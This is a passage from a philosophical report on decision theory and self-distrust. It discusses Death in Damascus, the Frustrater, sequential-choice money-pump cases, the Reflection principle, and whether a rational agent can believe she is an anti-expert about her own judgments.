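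Lu offers a more practical version of the reply. If the causal agent finishes deliberating with even probabilities, some arbitrary mechanism in him will make the choice, which is then in effect a coin toss. He could also toss a penny of his own, and either way he gets for free what the merchant is selling.

Whether this works depends on what Death can foresee. Schwarz distinguishes four cases in a 2017 post also called *Dicing with death*. The table converts his results to the scale used here, for a Death who is never wrong about anything he can foresee.

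| What Death can foresee | Causal agent, left undecided between the cities | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 50 | 45 |
| The coin, but not how indecision ends | 50 | 0 |
| How indecision ends, but not the coin | 0 | 45 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal agent does better in the first two rows and worse only in the third. The first two rows are perhaps unfair to the evidential agent, who would presumably also choose to remain undecided if he could do so at will. But the table shows that Ahmed's objection works only if Death can foresee how the man will break a tie in his own mind but not how a coin will land.

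Lu doubts that a man could coherently believe in such a Death, and considers two ways Death might predict the man's choice. Statistical models of the man's past behaviour would be a poor guide, because he has never met Death before and the meeting changes what he is likely to do. An exact simulation of his deliberation would end in a tie, as the deliberation does, and so would not reveal which city he picks.

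The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a simulation of the man's brain could continue past the tie at which a simulation of his reasons would stop. If he breaks ties by leaving through the nearer gate, or by whichever word comes into his head first, a predictor who knows enough about him could foresee that too. The predictor still couldn't foresee the result of a physically random coin toss. Lu is right that Ahmed doesn't explain how Death predicts the man's choice, but Ahmed's story isn't incoherent.

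Schwarz accepts the third row as a real difficulty. He denies that the causal agent should stay undecided there, since the toss and both cities all look better than staying undecided when Death can predict where he will go. But if the man becomes certain that he will buy the toss, going straight to Aleppo looks better by the amount of the fee, so adding the coin does not give him an equilibrium. Schwarz adds that deciding to toss the coin ranks first among the states that are not equilibria, if we rank them by how good each one looks to an agent in that state.

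Schwarz also tries to weaken the intuition that the man should obviously pay. If the merchant's price were the man's arms, an evidential agent would still buy the toss if he valued his arms at less than 49 points. Someone confident of buying it would think Death was equally likely to be in either city, and might well wonder why he should lose his arms for a chance of survival he could get by just going to Aleppo. The example makes it less obvious that the man should pay, but, as Schwarz recognises, it doesn't make refusing look any better, since a man who refuses will almost certainly die.

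### A goalkeeper with his eyes closed

Lu thinks people favour the coin because they confuse two situations. In one, you take a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99 per cent of shots by watching the kicker's face and muscles. Your coach gives you a device that sends your kick left or right at random, but using it leaves a small scar. You should use it at the last moment, and causal decision theory implies this too, because the goalkeeper has not yet decided which way to dive and the device stops him from predicting your kick.

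In the second situation, the goalkeeper makes up his mind when you step onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. He still saves 99 per cent of shots. Lu hopes most people will agree that the device is now useless, since the goalkeeper's decision is fixed and the device will only give you a scar. Death wrote his entry weeks ago, so the man in Damascus is in the second situation, even if he imagines he is in the first.

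The intuition, which some people will share, may come from doubting that the goalkeeper could be so good with his eyes closed. If he is that good, kickers score about half the time with the device and once in a hundred kicks without it. Anyone who takes those figures seriously has the same reason to use the device as the man has to buy the toss, and a causal decision theorist has the same reason to reject both, so the example mostly restates the disagreement.

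Lu grants that causal agents will do badly if the case is possible and the man cannot randomise for free, but attributes this to the bad situation Death has put them in. That answer is harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem, because a man who buys the toss is put in the same situation.

### Caution about risk

Solomon (2025) gives a different reply in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, accepting that taking the Frustrater's envelope can be sensible but denying that this counts against causal decision theory. Solomon points out that the envelope is safe while the boxes are a gamble. Many people prefer a safe option to a gamble with somewhat higher expected utility, and decision theorists disagreed about whether that is rational long before anyone proposed causal decision theory.

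Solomon uses a theory by Lara Buchak, in which an agent values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function leaves probabilities as they are, the result is ordinary expected utility. If it squares them, the agent is averse to risk. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.5 to the prediction that she would take the envelope, and 0.25 to each of the others. Her chance of getting at least $50 from box A is 0.75, and her chance of getting $100 is 0.25, so its value to her is

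50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

Box B has the same value, and the envelope is worth 40, so she takes the envelope. She uses only her present probabilities for what is in the boxes, as a causal agent should.

This makes taking the envelope permissible but not required, which is less than Spencer and Wells want. If the agent becomes sure enough that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, she will think each box holds $50 and prefer a box. When the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, Solomon finds an equilibrium at which the agent is about 85 per cent likely to take the envelope and is indifferent between all three options. Solomon thinks causalists should want no more than permissibility, since the case for a requirement depends on treating the agent's choice as evidence about the boxes. Causalists who consider risk aversion irrational can instead dismiss the intuition about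 the envelope as another example of risk aversion.

Solomon acknowledges that risk aversion does not help with the coin. The coin and the cities all have the same worst outcome and, at the tie, the same chance of a better one. The merchant's fee does not change this. With squared probabilities, a city is worth 100 × 0.5² = 25 at the tie and the toss is worth 20, so the man still refuses the toss.

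A risk-averse agent takes the envelope because she dislikes the gamble, not because she distrusts herself. In a new variation, which is not Solomon's, nobody has predicted anything, and someone has tossed a coin to decide which box gets the whole $100. On Solomon's weighting, each box is worth 25 and she still prefers the envelope, even though her own choice is no longer evidence that she will lose.

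Borchert offers another argument that the envelope is permissible. Suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would be arbitrary to assign an exact probability to the next item being toothpaste. Borchert thinks the agent who faces the Frustrater is in a similar position. She may know how often the predictor is right about people who take each option, but she cannot infer from this alone how likely it is that the $100 is in box A, and Borchert denies that she can properly use her expectations about her own choice to work it out. If she has no exact probability for the boxes' contents, U is undefined for each box, and causal decision theory does not rule out the envelope.

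As Borchert acknowledges, the argument has the drawback of also leaving U undefined in Newcomb's problem. A causalist then has to justify taking both boxes by the separate principle that one should not choose an option that is worse in every state. The argument would allow the man in Damascus to buy the toss, since neither city is better than the toss in both states. But it would not require him to buy it, and Ahmed thinks he should.

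### Can a two-boxer take the envelope?

These replies leave open a middle position, held by some philosophers, that people should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and also take the Frustrater's envelope. Causal decision theory supports the first choice, and evidential decision theory supports the second. Borchert and Spencer (2024) argue in *Newcomb, Frustrated* that it is very hard to construct a theory that supports both.

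This case combines the two problems. The boxes now hold $200 in total, divided in the same frustrating way, and the agent may take the $40 envelope for nothing or pay $20 for it. If a second predictor foresaw that the agent would pay, she added $40 to the envelope and to each box. Paying resembles taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the agent gives up money for a reward that is already fixed. Someone who holds the middle position should therefore take the envelope without paying.

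She can't reach that verdict by averaging V and U, because no weighting makes the free envelope the best option. Paying has a V 20 higher than taking the envelope for nothing and a U 20 lower, so paying scores higher if V has more than half the weight. One of the boxes always has a U at least 60 higher than the free envelope and a V only 40 lower, so that box scores higher if V has half the weight or less.

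More elaborate theories also fail to fit some cases. J. Dmitri Gallow's theory, which Borchert and Spencer compare to graded ratifiability, recommends the envelope in the original Frustrater. If the boxes contain a total of $200 instead of $100, it recommends a box, though the agent is just as likely to pick the empty one. It also recommends a box in the combined problem, where an earlier theory of Spencer's recommends paying the $20. No decision theory yet fits all of these cases for an agent who will pay to avoid a frustrating choice but will not otherwise pay for good news.

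### How far the distrust reaches

The evidential agent who buys the coin toss comes closer to distrusting himself than any agent considered so far. He seems to meet all three conditions, since he expects any city he chooses to be the wrong one, leaves the choice to the coin, and does so because of that expectation.

But the first condition is about his considered judgment, which is that he should buy the toss, and he does not expect that judgment to be mistaken. He thinks the toss raises his chance of survival from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. He ranks the cities equally, so he makes no judgment about them that he expects to be false either, though he distrusts the act of picking one.

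The functional agent is in the same position, and so is anyone who takes the Frustrater's envelope because she expects to pick the wrong box. A lexical ratificationist who buys the toss is slightly different, since she expects to think afterwards that she would have done 5 points better by going straight to a city. She will regret the fee, but she still thinks she ought to have bought the toss.

The causal agent who hires the guide does not distrust even his choice of city in the relevant way. Before he hires her, he thinks each city is equally likely to be safe or not. If she picks Aleppo, he will think it 70 per cent likely to be safe and agree that he should go there. He is like a patient who follows a doctor's advice and comes to share the doctor's opinion.

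A different merchant can make the evidential agent distrust his choice to delegate as well. Suppose the merchant also predicts people and is right 99 times in 100. (This example and its figures are new.) He sells a fair coin to those he expected to refuse, and a coin that always leads to Death to those he expected to buy. Buying then has a news value of 0.99 × (−5) + 0.01 × 45 = −4.5, compared with 1 for choosing a city, so the man refuses, and he trusts his refusal.

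A second merchant now offers, for another 5 points, to toss a fair coin that decides whether the man buys from the first. Neither Death nor the first merchant can predict this toss, and the first merchant is equally likely to have prepared either kind of coin for someone who leaves the choice to chance. If the toss makes the man buy, his expected value is 20, the average of −5 and 45. If it makes him refuse, his expected value is 1. The average of these is 10.5, so the second merchant's offer is worth 5.5 after the 5-point fee, and the man accepts it. He now distrusts his choice of city and his choice about whether to buy from the first merchant, but he is confident that he was right to pay the second.

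## Can an agent expect its own later choice to be mistaken?

The man in Damascus trusts whatever judgment he is acting on, even when that judgment is to decide by tossing a coin. He should find it easier to distrust a later judgment, since he can assess it before he has to act on it. A drinker who leaves his car keys with his wife distrusts his later judgment because he expects to be drunk. It is harder to say whether someone can coherently distrust a later self who will be sober, well informed and rational.

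### Trusting one's later opinions

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen defends a principle he had proposed in 1984, called Reflection, which seems to rule such distrust out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* writes it as

P₀(q | P₁(q) = x) = x

P₀ stands for a person's degrees of belief now and P₁ for her degrees of belief at some later time. If she supposes that she will be 80 per cent sure of rain tomorrow morning, she should, under that supposition, be 80 per cent sure of it now. Her present probability for rain should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

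Van Fraassen supports the idea with the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain in the evening and revises the figure overnight. Suppose that, under the forecaster's own rules, any data that could come in would bring the figure below 20 per cent by morning. Then something was wrong with the evening forecast, because he could have known which way he would revise it. This cannot happen to someone who updates by conditionalization, which means responding to new evidence by adopting the probabilities she already had on the supposition of that evidence.

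Ulysses is the best-known problem for Reflection. He believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects the Sirens' song to convince him that it would bring peace and happiness, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Reflection would require him to adopt that later belief now, and most philosophers accept that he shouldn't. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, repeats one of many similar cases, in which a drug makes people 99 per cent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take the drug has no reason to think she will be able to fly.

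Van Fraassen denies that such cases are exceptions. If the song leaves Ulysses unable to manage his opinions, what he shouts from the mast does not express an opinion of his, and Reflection does not apply. If he can still manage them, he should resolve to correct for the song. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency makes people believe in materialism, and that he will have this deficiency for the next five years. The scientist should expect to feel drawn to materialism, but he need not treat the feeling as his considered opinion. On either view of Ulysses, he distrusts an impaired self rather than a considered judgment.

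Briggs proposes that a person should obey Reflection only if she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. This qualified principle follows from the laws of probability, given a few idealising assumptions such as perfect knowledge of one's own present beliefs. Someone who expects to be drugged can violate the original principle without breaking those laws. A bookmaker could still offer her a series of bets on which she would lose money whatever happened, but Briggs argues that this vulnerability reveals "self-doubt" rather than incoherence.

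Under the qualified principle, a person who is certain that her later self will respond properly to true evidence cannot coherently expect that self's degrees of belief to be too high or too low, but she might still expect it to choose badly.

### Paying to avoid an offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an agent in this position. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction has a 0.75 probability of being right. Any box he buys therefore has a 0.25 chance of containing the money, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average, whereas he would lose nothing if he bought neither.

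A causal agent buys a box anyway. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first box and the second, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 0.5 or more. The U of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and the U of buying nothing is $0. Once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that his box is probably empty.

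The seller could still profit if she were right only 55 per cent of the time instead of 75. She could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, and a causal agent would still buy. She would make about five cents on an average sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are often this predictable. By October 2020, one online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

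In the second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit himself on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. A causal agent who knows that he will follow the same theory on Tuesday pays the $0.20, although he would keep all his money by refusing both offers. He cannot yet buy a box on Monday, so he treats the purchase as he would any other future event and expects to lose $0.25 on it.

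| | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday, if the boxes tie |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a box on Tuesday | −$0.25 | $0.50 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Pay to cancel the offer | −$0.20 | No longer possible |

The buyer's beliefs need not change between the two days. Suppose he is certain that the seller predicted he would buy a box, but has no idea which one. On Monday, and on Tuesday before he picks, he thinks each box is 50 per cent likely to be full, but that whichever box he ends up buying is only 25 per cent likely to be full. He satisfies Reflection, but he values the purchase using the 25 per cent on Monday and the 50 per cent on Tuesday.

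Under evidential decision theory, he would use the 25 per cent on both days, so he would buy nothing on Tuesday and have no reason to pay on Monday. A functional agent would do the same if the seller predicts by modelling his reasoning. But an evidential agent who knew that he would switch to causal decision theory overnight would pay the $0.20. In another variation, the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, makes Monday's decision for him. If they are both causal agents, she pays so that he won't be offered the boxes.

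### Is Tuesday's purchase rational?

Some causal decision theorists would deny that the buyer's later self is following their theory. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, holds that an option must maximise U at the time of choice, when the agent takes his own decision into account. Neither box meets this condition, just as neither city would in Damascus. Buying nothing doesn't meet it either, because a buyer who has decided to buy nothing will think both boxes are probably full. Schwarz thinks the buyer should stay undecided if the seller cannot foresee how his indecision will end. The buyer can then expect to make a profit on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday.

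If the seller can foresee how it will end, there is no equilibrium. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is then better than buying a box, so paying the $0.20 would again be a waste. He also finds it understandable to say that no option is permitted or forbidden. In that case, paying on Monday may be sensible, but only for someone who expects to buy a box on Tuesday for some other reason. Such a person is more like Ulysses than like someone who distrusts a rational later self.

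On Armendt's and Joyce's accounts, the purchase seems rational, since at least one box always has a higher U than buying nothing, and at Joyce's equilibrium both boxes do. Choosing by tossing an unpredictable coin would protect the buyer, but like the man in Damascus, he has no positive reason to toss one. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the seller could watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she saw one. The causal agent would then buy a box without tossing a coin.

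### Thirty-five dollars or a choice

Spencer constructs a similar case in which the agent need not pay anyone. In Two Rooms, which Solomon also calls Two Doors, an agent must enter one of two rooms. The first contains $35. In the second she would face the Frustrater, with his two boxes and $40 envelope. If she knows she follows causal decision theory, she knows that there she would take a box, and that it would almost certainly be empty. So she takes the $35, although she could have had $40 by entering the second room and taking the envelope.

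Spencer argues that this violates what he calls the Guaranteed Principle. Under this principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision in which she knows that some option would give her a given sum to one in which every option would give her the same smaller sum. It rests on the idea that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options. The principle does not apply to people who expect to choose irrationally. For example, someone with a lesion that makes her pick the worst available option would be wise to take the $35.

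Spencer thinks the causal agent's mistake is her disposition to take a box, not her choice of room. Given what she would do in the second room, $35 is the better bet. He also thinks a perfectly rational agent never needs to protect herself from her own dispositions. If he is right, anyone with good reason to bind her later self must expect that self to be less than fully rational.

Solomon again appeals to risk aversion. A causal agent who will take the envelope expects $40 from the second room, so she enters it, as Spencer thinks she should. Solomon admits that this does not help causalists who consider risk aversion irrational, and that risk aversion does not obviously explain why taking the $35 seems wrong.

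The reply also works only if she is nearly certain that she will take the envelope. At Solomon's equilibrium, with a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, she is only about 85 per cent likely to do so. If she takes a box, it is empty nine times in ten, so her chance of leaving the second room with nothing is about 13 per cent. On Solomon's weighting, which squares probabilities, the room is worth about 40 × 0.87² = $30 to her. (This calculation is new to this report.) She should still take the $35, because her risk aversion also makes her wary of what she might do in the second room.

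### Does it matter that the two selves disagree?

A decision theory is dynamically inconsistent when it recommends one plan beforehand and a different act when the time comes. Causal decision theorists already accept some of this inconsistency. They think that if Newcomb's predictor will scan your brain on Friday, you should pay on Thursday to commit yourself to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in. But they also think you should take both boxes after the scan. When both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent would pay before looking to commit herself to taking one box, because this would be good news about what the boxes contain. After looking, she takes both. A functional agent doesn't need to commit herself in this case, since she would take one box even after seeing the money.

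Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that such changes can be reasonable, because in the meantime the causal agent loses his influence over the prediction and the evidential agent's choice stops being evidence about the boxes. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

A defender can answer that the buyer's options change between the two days. On Monday he can decide only whether he will get to choose a box on Tuesday. Joyce, quoted in *Frustration and Delay*, states the general rule that future acts are "treated not as current options, but as potential outcomes" of what one does now. This is a principled reason for the two valuations, because causal decision theory is about what the agent can bring about. But it does not make the lost $0.20 easier to accept, because the buyer wants the same money on both days and has the same evidence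 about where it is.

Some philosophers argue that predictable losses can be rational by treating a person's successive selves as separate agents, who may each act rationally and still do badly together. Spencer accepts this for a case he adapts from Ahmed, in which an agent takes one or two boxes from a predictor and then bets on whether the prediction was right. Each self makes the choice that looks best to it, and together they lose $15 for certain, although another pair of choices would have won $25 for certain. Spencer compares the two selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison works because the first choice changes the agent's beliefs about the boxes, so the two selves value the same plans differently.

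A conflict between the agent's selves cannot explain why she stays out of the second room in Two Rooms. If she thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, both selves value the plan of taking a given box at $50 and the plan of taking the envelope at $40, both more than $35. Schwarz makes the related point that agents who care only about the same total cannot create a tragedy of the commons.

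The disagreement also disappears if the agent follows whichever policy he would have committed himself to at the start. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT. The buyer would then keep his $0.20 on Monday, because a policy of buying nothing is better than a policy of paying to buy nothing. But the original version has only one decision, so policy-CDT changes nothing there, and he would still buy a box and lose $0.25 on average.

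It is also unclear when the policy should start. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he follows the policy he would have chosen before deciding about the peppermint, he takes one box. If he had no decision to make on Thursday, his first decision would come after the scan, and he would take both boxes. Few causal decision theorists would want the number of boxes he takes to depend on whether he had an earlier decision to make about a peppermint.

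### What the earlier self distrusts

The buyer who pays on Monday comes close to meeting the first condition for self-distrust, at least about his later self. He coherently expects that on Tuesday, after using all his evidence, he will judge it better to buy a box than to buy nothing. On Monday he thinks that acting on that judgment would cost him money. But if he accepts causal decision theory, he cannot call the later judgment irrational. He is paying to prevent himself from doing what he believes he ought to do on Tuesday. Ulysses doesn't face this difficulty because he thinks his later self will be wrong about the rocks.

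The buyer also acts because of what he expects, as the third condition requires. It is less clear that anyone defers. On Monday he follows his Monday judgment, which he trusts completely. On Tuesday he has not let anyone's judgment replace his own; there are just no boxes for him to buy. Suppose, as a new addition to the case, that the seller broke her word and came back on Tuesday offering either box for $1.30. At the tie he would value a box at $1.50, so he would buy one. On Monday he would have expected that purchase to lose him $0.55.

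In Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay*, the two selves are only five minutes apart. One of two boxes holds $1,000,000. A brain scan has already indicated which box the agent will end up taking, and the money is in the other one. He may take either box now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose in five minutes. Accepting the $1,000 makes no difference to which box he takes or to where the million is. If the scan is right 99 times in 100, waiting is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000 to a causal agent, while at least one of the boxes is worth $500,000 or more to him now. He therefore turns down the $1,000. An evidential agent accepts it, because she expects to pick the empty box whenever she chooses.

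The causal agent would give up any sum below $490,000 to stop his later self from choosing, even though that self would have the same evidence and aims, and the scan has predicted a choice made now just as reliably as one made in five minutes. Yet if someone forced him to wait, then when the time came he would again value at least one of the boxes at $500,000 or more and would trust himself to choose.

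## Can an agent believe that its present judgment is probably wrong?

A person who pays to stop her later self from choosing still trusts the judgment that leads her to pay. A more thorough self-doubter would distrust a judgment while making it. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) describes a medical resident who has just diagnosed a patient when a nurse tells her that she has been awake for 36 hours. The resident can surely wonder whether her diagnosis is right, but it is less clear that she can think it is probably wrong and still believe it.

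### The anti-expert

In the extreme form of this self-doubt, a person thinks she is an anti-expert about some claim p, meaning that either she believes p and it is false, or she does not believe p and it is true. Everyone is occasionally an anti-expert in this sense, just by making an ordinary mistake. The case is difficult when a person has evidence that she will be one whatever she thinks.

Earl Conee invented a case in 1982, which Christensen retells. A neurologist knows of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state, S, exactly when their brains are not in it. She has watched many trials and is convinced that the device works. She is also confident that her own brain is not in S. Then someone puts the device on her head and switches it on. Whether she keeps her belief or changes her mind, she then has excellent evidence that she is wrong. A colleague who can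 find out what she believes about her brain can avoid this problem by believing the opposite.

Roy Sorensen argued that a rational person in her position cannot believe that she is an anti-expert. Suppose that her beliefs are consistent, that she knows what she believes, and that she draws the obvious conclusions. Suppose also that she believes she is an anti-expert about p. There are two possibilities:

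- She believes p, and knows that she does. An anti-expert who believes p is mistaken, so she must conclude that p is false, which contradicts what she already believes.
- She does not believe p, and knows that she does not. An anti-expert who does not believe p is missing a truth, so she must conclude that p is true. But then she believes p after all.

The argument shows that she cannot consistently believe she is an anti-expert, but it leaves open whether she is one. Moore's paradox has the same structure. If it is raining and someone has not looked outside, she may well not believe that it is raining. Other people can say this about her, but she can't sensibly say, "It is raining, but I don't believe it."

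The second half of the proof relies on more than consistency. A person who does not believe p could accept that she is an anti-expert and know that she lacks the belief, yet never draw the conclusion that follows from the two. Conee thinks she should do exactly this.

### How likely can she think it is that she is wrong?

Few people are certain of much, so the argument needs a version for degrees of belief. Take a question with two possible answers, and let g be the one that a person thinks at least as likely as the other. This is her best guess, and P(g) is at least 1/2. If she is coherent and certain what her best guess is, then

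P(my best guess is wrong) = P(g is false) = 1 − P(g) ≤ 1/2

The first step uses her self-knowledge. Since she is certain that g is her best guess, she must give "my best guess is wrong" the same probability as "g is false". She can think at most that she is as likely to be wrong as right, and only if she is evenly divided between the answers.

The limit gets tighter as she becomes more confident. Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on epistemic self-doubt, illustrates this with a modest-sounding admission: there is more than a 5 per cent chance that either I am over 99 per cent sure of this claim and it is false, or I am under 1 per cent sure of it and it is true. Someone who knows she is over 99 per cent sure of the claim cannot coherently admit this, because she gives the claim less than a 1 per cent chance of being false.

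Imperfect self-knowledge raises the limit only a little. If the person gives probability e to being mistaken about which answer she favours, she can give a probability of at most 1/2 + e to her best guess being wrong. To be 90 per cent sure that it is wrong, she would need to think there is at least a 40 per cent chance that she is mistaken about which answer she favours. Some people might be that unsure of their own buried prejudices, but a doctor who has just written down a diagnosis is unlikely to be that unsure of which diagnosis she favours.

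Two common kinds of self-doubt are compatible with the limit. The first can arise when a question has more than two possible answers. A doctor who gives five diseases probabilities of 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15 per cent should think her best guess is 70 per cent likely to be wrong. But her considered judgment is the whole set of probabilities, and she need not doubt those.

Sorensen points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* that an author can sensibly write in her preface that the book contains some mistake. If she is 99 per cent sure of each of 300 claims, she should expect about three of them to be false. If the claims are independent, she should be about 95 per cent sure that at least one is. But she can't sensibly pick out a particular claim and say that she believes it falsely.

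### Egan and Elga's bound

Egan and Elga also consider a person's accuracy over a whole subject. Christensen (2007) reports in *Epistemic Self-Respect* that they measure inaccuracy by the Brier score. For a single claim, this is the squared difference between a person's degree of belief and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. Egan and Elga assume that a rational person is coherent, certain of her own degrees of belief, and reasonably accurate about them. They prove that such a person can give only a low probability to her beliefs about a subject being generally inaccurate.

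A simple calculation, which is not their proof, suggests why. If someone's degree of belief in a claim is c, she expects her Brier score for it to be

c × (1 − c)² + (1 − c) × c² = c × (1 − c)

| Degree of belief in the claim | Score she expects | Score if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The expected score is never above 0.25, the score she would get by staying evenly divided about everything. So a coherent person who knows her own opinions can't expect them to do worse than having no opinion either way. An anti-expert does much worse. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of one falsehood after another scores 0.81.

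Egan and Elga conclude that it is never rational to consider oneself an anti-expert, because anyone who does is either incoherent or has a poor grasp of their own beliefs. Christensen doubts one of their assumptions. People can be wrong about their degrees of belief, and even an ideally rational person should not be absolutely certain that she is right about hers. Their result therefore does not apply to her directly. Christensen still thinks the insight behind it is correct, and the small effect of e in the calculation above supports this.

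### Why suspending judgment can be stable

Egan and Elga illustrate unreliability, as opposed to anti-reliability, with a teacher whose memory for names is getting worse. He used to be 99 per cent sure that a certain student was called Sarah, but taking his failing memory into account lowers his confidence to 90 per cent. He still believes that her name is Sarah, but it now takes less evidence to change his mind. He then overhears someone call her Kate. Suppose he would be 20 times as likely to hear this if her name was not Sarah (a figure added here for illustration). His confidence in "Sarah" drops to 31 per cent, whereas it would still be 83 per cent if he had ignored the news about his memory.

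Anti-reliability calls for a more drastic change. In an example from Egan and Elga, a geologist looks into the record of a Professor Z and finds that Z's opinions about geology are highly inaccurate. She can reasonably believe this about a colleague, but then she discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga say that she should change her geological opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert.

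She might try to do this by reversing all her opinions, but that can fail. Another of their characters is a navigator who reliably goes wrong when he has to decide on a difficult turn. If he leans toward the left turn, the right one is usually correct. If he notices this and decides on the right turn instead, the left one is usually correct, because he is wrong just as often when he tries to compensate. Egan and Elga recommend that he suspend judgment. His record is evidence against any verdict he might reach, but while he is evenly divided he has reached none, so he has no reason to change his mind.

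The remedy works only if the record contains no information about cases of suspended judgment. In a variant that Egan and Elga mention, the navigator also knows that the correct turn is left whenever he ends up undecided, so no attitude he could take is stable.

Whether any degree of belief is right in Conee's case depends on details of the device that he did not need to specify. Suppose the device responds to degrees of belief, so that someone who is x sure of being in S has a 1 − x chance of being in S. A person who is 50 per cent sure then has the right degree of belief. But if the device puts her brain in S whenever she is no more than 50 per cent sure of it, and takes it out of S whenever she is surer than that, no degree of belief is right. Arntzenius needed deliberation to be continuous for a similar reason, to guarantee that it had an equilibrium.

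### Disapproving of one's own confidence

Someone might doubt her judgment without thinking that it is probably false. The sleepless doctor might be 95 per cent sure of her diagnosis and think that 70 per cent would be more appropriate. Philosophers usually discuss this using a present-tense version of the Reflection principle, which Christensen also calls Self-Respect:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x

Here P stands for the person's present degrees of belief both times. On the supposition that she is 80 per cent sure of rain, she should be 80 per cent sure of rain. Van Fraassen thought this part of Reflection uncontroversial. Roush gives the name "Refraction" to a particular way of violating it:

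P(q | P(q) = x) < x

A person in this state regards her own confidence, if it is x, as too high.

Coherence and perfect self-knowledge together rule out Refraction. If an agent is certain that her degree of belief in q is x, then supposing that it is x adds nothing to what she already thinks. Her probability for q on that supposition is therefore the same as her unconditional probability for q, which is x.

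Christensen shows how much depends on the self-knowledge. People are much more likely to think they are the Messiah than to be him. Suppose psychologists persuade Christensen that he might, without noticing it, have a one-in-10,000 degree of belief that he is the Messiah. On the supposition that he does, he should still put the chance of his being the Messiah below one in a million. This is a clear case of Refraction, and it seems sensible. It can also be coherent if he thinks he probably doesn't have the degree of belief he disapproves of.

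A second example removes that escape. Christensen imagines planning a walk around London while suspecting himself of optimism. On the supposition that he is 80 per cent sure of sunshine, he puts the chance of sunshine at 60 per cent. He is 90 per cent sure that he is 80 per cent sure of sunshine, and in fact he is. His overall probability for sunshine should then be

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × y

where y is his probability for sunshine on the supposition that his degree of belief is something else. Whatever y is, the total lies between 0.54 and 0.64. But his actual degree of belief is 0.8, so he is incoherent. He has evidence about his optimism and has not used it in the way that he himself thinks he should.

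Christensen argues that this has less to do with the self than it appears to. Suppose his wife's opinions about the weather are close to his own, though he may not realise it. If he is confident and correct about what she thinks, he cannot coherently consider her much too optimistic while remaining as optimistic as she is. The rule in both cases is that a person should not ignore what she herself takes to be evidence about whether a claim is true.

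### Can she revise because she doubts herself?

Roush thinks these results leave self-doubt with no useful role. The geologist is supposed to change her opinions because she has learned that she is an anti-expert. But Egan and Elga say that a rational person never believes that she is one now, only that she has been one. Roush objects that a belief about her past self gives her no reason to change her opinions now. Roush makes a similar objection about the forgetful teacher. The calculation shows how he should respond to overhearing "Kate" once he is only 90 per cent sure of "Sarah", but not why his failing memory should have lowered his confidence from 99 per cent in the first place.

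Roush concludes that someone with evidence of her own unreliability has three options. She can judge herself unreliable, which gives her a reason to revise her opinion but makes her incoherent. She can revise her opinion without judging herself unreliable, but then she has no reason for the revision. Or she can keep her opinion and not judge herself unreliable, which ignores the evidence.

The objection is serious, but it seems to overlook how much of a person's present confidence rests on work she did earlier. The sleepless doctor is 95 per cent sure because of how she put the symptoms together an hour ago. Suppose she has long believed that diagnoses like this one are right only 70 per cent of the time when the doctor has not slept. When the nurse speaks, she should go straight from 95 per cent to 70. Her reason is that she made the diagnosis while tired, and she need never be 95 per cent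 sure while also thinking she ought to be less sure.

This reply works best if the doctor had a settled view about the effects of sleeplessness before she was tired. It helps less if she has to work them out while tired. Even when the reply works, she does not end up expecting her considered judgment to be mistaken, because she has resolved her doubt by judging the diagnosis 70 per cent likely to be right.

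### Refusing the conclusion or refusing the evidence

The neurologist cannot remove her doubt so easily, at least if the device leaves no degree of belief stable. In a 1987 paper, Conee advised suspending judgment about whether her brain is in S. On this view, she may accept that the device works and that she does not believe she is in S, but she should not conclude that she is in S, even though the two together imply it. Conee defended this as the least bad option, because she would fail to believe something evidently true, whereas drawing the conclusion would make her believe something evidently false.

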